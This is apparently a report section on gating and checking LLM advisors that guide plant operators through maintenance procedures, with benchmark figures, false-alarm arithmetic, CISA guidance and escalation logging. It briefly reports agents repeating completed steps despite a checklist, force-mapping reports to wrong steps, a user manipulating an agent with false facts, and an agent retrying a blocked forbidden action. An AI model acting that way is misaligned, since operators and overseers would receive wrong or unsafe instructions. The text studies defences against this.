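In the ablation, removing the post-decision controllers lowered in-house success only from 57.26% to 55.71%, and removing the pre-decision ones too lowered it to 43.75%. On SGD, removing the post-decision controllers caused the larger drop, from 16.67% to 8.33%, and removing the pre-decision ones too lowered success to 7.69%. The controllers probably help, but the figures are too unreliable to show which kind helps more, and they shouldn't be combined with the main results.

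### Enforcing a rule and enforcing a judgement

A cleaner experiment comes from Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* A simulated user gives an agent a project plan, such as selecting a vendor and placing an order, and then asks for steps out of order, cancels some and has others redone. The rules and the model stay the same, and only the way the agent learns the state of the project changes. These are the results for Qwen3-235B without written reasoning on each turn:

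| How the agent learns the state | Episodes that met the strict success test |
| --- | --- |
| From the conversation alone | 38% |
| From an accurate checklist | 55% |
| From an instruction each turn saying what the state implies | 84% |
| From the same instruction, with a gate that refuses violations | 98% |

In one episode, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking for it to be redone. The agent noted that the checklist marked the step as done, but repeated it anyway. An advisor that has "current step: N1" only in its prompt could ignore that line in the same way. When the model reasoned in writing on each turn, the instruction and the gate no longer differed significantly.

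The gate used for the 98% result was close to a permitted-move check. It blocked steps that were cancelled, already done or still waiting on another step, and allowed all others, including ones the user hadn't requested. A stricter version, closer to the entailment check, also blocks steps that don't match the request.

In the project tests, the model that matched requests to steps (the matcher) agreed with the script at least 99.7% of the time, so a gate could safely rely on it. Two outside benchmarks show where a gate can no longer do so. On tasks governed by an airline's policy, the gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but it changed nothing for a smaller model that rarely broke the policy. On PM-Bench, where the agent must recognise from free text when to act, showing the record worked at least as well as either gate. The smaller model did worse there when the matcher's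 judgement was enforced than when it had only the conversation.

Recognising an off-procedure report looks more like PM-Bench than like the airline case. A program can look up whether an edge joins N1 and N4, but deciding whether "sounds rough down by the tail end" answers the tension question takes judgement. The evidence for external gates is therefore strongest for the permitted-move check, which misses wrong steps to a neighbouring node, and weakest for the entailment check, which would catch them.

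### How many stops an operator would see

Suppose an advisor handles 1,000 turns, and 50 of them are off-procedure. If it force-maps 25.6% of those 50, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash in DiagFlowBench, about 13 operators would receive a wrong step without a checker. A checker that catches 80% of these errors would stop about 10 and miss about 3. If it also wrongly stops 5% of the 950 valid turns, that adds about 48 needless stops. The 80%, the 5% and the number of off-procedure turns are invented.

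Only about one in six of the 58 stops is justified, so most of what operators see of the checker is interference. This happens even with a small error rate because there are 950 valid turns that the checker could wrongly stop. For half the stops to be justified, it would have to stop no more than about 1.1% of valid turns.

The check may still be worthwhile. It prevents 10 wrong steps but causes 48 interruptions, so it does more good than harm if a wrong step is more than about five times as harmful as an interruption. "Return to service" with a guard loose is easily that harmful, but a needless look at a roller may well not be. A plant could therefore run the check only before steps that change something on the machine. If half the valid turns lead only to another question, this would reduce the needless stops to about 24, and the wrong steps left unchecked would mostly do little harm.

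A plant should also test the checker on reports that its own advisor has already got wrong, because an 80% catch rate across all off-procedure reports may not hold for those. At that rate, the checker misses 10 of the 50 off-procedure reports. If the misses are spread evenly, two or three fall among the 13 that the advisor force-maps. If the same wording causes both models to fail, all 10 could fall among those 13, and the checker would stop only 3 wrong steps.

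Whether operators would tolerate 48 needless stops depends largely on what a stop involves. An operator can answer "Do you mean the tension is in range?" in a few seconds, but a locked screen and a call to the maintenance lead may take twenty minutes. At ten turns a job, nearly every second job would have a needless stop. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine government agencies in seven countries, warns that alarm errors distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes.

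Operators may also learn to type "tension yes" if the check accepts it but stops "needle's sitting just inside the green". The check would then stop fewer reports, but the reports would contain less information.

### Checking the machine as well as the words

An entailment check treats everything the operator reports as true, even if the operator only assumes that a valve is closed. Where the machine has sensors, the program can compare the report with their readings.

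*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) shows the advantage of checking steps outside the model in an office setting. In one task, the user gives false background information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With a gate that looked up the facts in the database and blocked the cancellation, the system handled the task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 without the gate.

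*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to faults in process plants. Language models propose a recovery plan, and exact checks then compare it with the plant's interlocks (rules that block dangerous combinations of settings) and operating limits. A simulation tests whether the process can follow the plan. If no plan passes within a set time, a safety system takes over. With GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, the method found valid plans fast enough for a simulated mixing unit and a simulated stirred chemical reactor.

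These checks establish that an action is safe in the plant's present state, not that the fault calls for it. Cleaning a roller that is already clean passes when the drive is isolated, because it breaks no interlock and exceeds no limit. A state check could catch "Return to service" while a guard switch reads open.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for nuclear control rooms. The system maps written emergency procedures onto a graph of the control screens, and a classifier reads 33 plant parameters to diagnose what has happened. One component simulates the operator's thinking to predict delays and confusion, and another uses a language model to estimate the chance of human error. When the combined risk exceeds a threshold, a safety gate limits the system to making suggestions and requires a person's approval.

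Xiao and colleagues say that automatic diagnosis eliminates the errors people make when diagnosing faults. But the classifier makes errors too. They may be rarer, but the classifier could assign high confidence to a wrong diagnosis and send the crew to the wrong procedure. The risk estimate also depends partly on a language model. So far the team has tested the framework only on a simulator.

Live readings also cover only what someone thought to measure. Few conveyors have a sensor that can detect a cracked bracket or a squeal, so noticing these problems usually depends on the operator. They are also the problems most likely to fall outside the procedure.

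### What official guidance asks for

The guidance from CISA, the American agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, covers operational technology, the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is explicitly voluntary, so it does not require any plant to build the checks described here.

It nevertheless advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", but it doesn't define when advice to an operator becomes a safety decision. Telling someone to restart a belt seems clearly to be one, while asking whether the tension is in range presumably isn't. Under a cautious reading, the advisor could present "Return to service" only after a person had confirmed that the machine was ready.

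Several other recommendations apply directly. Owners should compare how often the system raises false alarms with how often there is a real problem to find, the comparison that made the invented checker look so poor. They should set thresholds for going back to a system without AI. For the conveyor, that could mean using the paper chart if the checker stops too many turns in a shift. They should also train staff to confirm the system's output by other means, including their own senses, as when an operator hears a bearing squeal.

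The guidance describes hallucination as plausible but false responses or data, and lists the risks of giving operators incorrect information. It doesn't mention genuine instructions applied to the wrong case. A plant that followed it by checking only for invented steps would not catch forced mapping.

### Referring the report and revising the procedure

When the program blocks a step, it also needs to provide a next one. In another task from *Reason Less, Verify More*, the gate blocked the forbidden action each time, but the agent kept trying it and failed all five attempts. An advisor could similarly keep asking an operator the tension question while the bearing gets louder. One clarifying question is usually enough. If the second reply matches nothing either, the program should pass the report to a named person.

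Not every stop can go to that person. In the invented example, the advisor would also decline about 36 off-procedure reports by itself. Together with the 58 stops, that makes about 94 interruptions per 1,000 turns, or nearly one per ten-turn job. The clarifying question should resolve most of the needless stops, and the maintenance lead should see only what remains.

The program can make the lead's work easier by sending the operator's exact words, the current step, the answers so far and the step the model proposed. It should search the plant's other procedures first. If the in-car assistant replies that it can't check the rear window but hasn't tried, a gate forces it to read the window's position. An advisor could likewise be required to search the other procedures before replying that none covers a squealing bearing.

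The record should include the lead's decision, the procedure's revision number, the labels the checker tried and the result for each. CISA recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI systems under an identity separate from those of users and other machines. In the conveyor example, an investigator could then see that the operator reported the squeal, the model proposed cleaning the roller, the checker blocked that step and the lead ordered a new bearing.

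Sorting the same records by step shows where the procedure needs work. Five reports of bearing noise at N1 suggest that the step needs another branch, perhaps "bearing noisy", which would lead to a new step to isolate the drive and call a fitter. Five versions of "needle's below the green" that the checker failed to match suggest that the procedure is fine but the label needs rewording. Bosch already uses its list of unanswered questions to decide which maintenance records to add.

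The log contains only the turns that someone or something stopped, so it can miss a forced mapping that got past the checker and looks like a normal step. Reading a random sample of the turns that passed, perhaps 50 a month, would find some of these mappings and give the plant a first estimate of its own forced-mapping rate.

A new branch still has to go through the plant's usual review before the advisor can use it. The language model can draft the wording, but the people who approve procedures should decide whether to stop the line for a squealing bearing.
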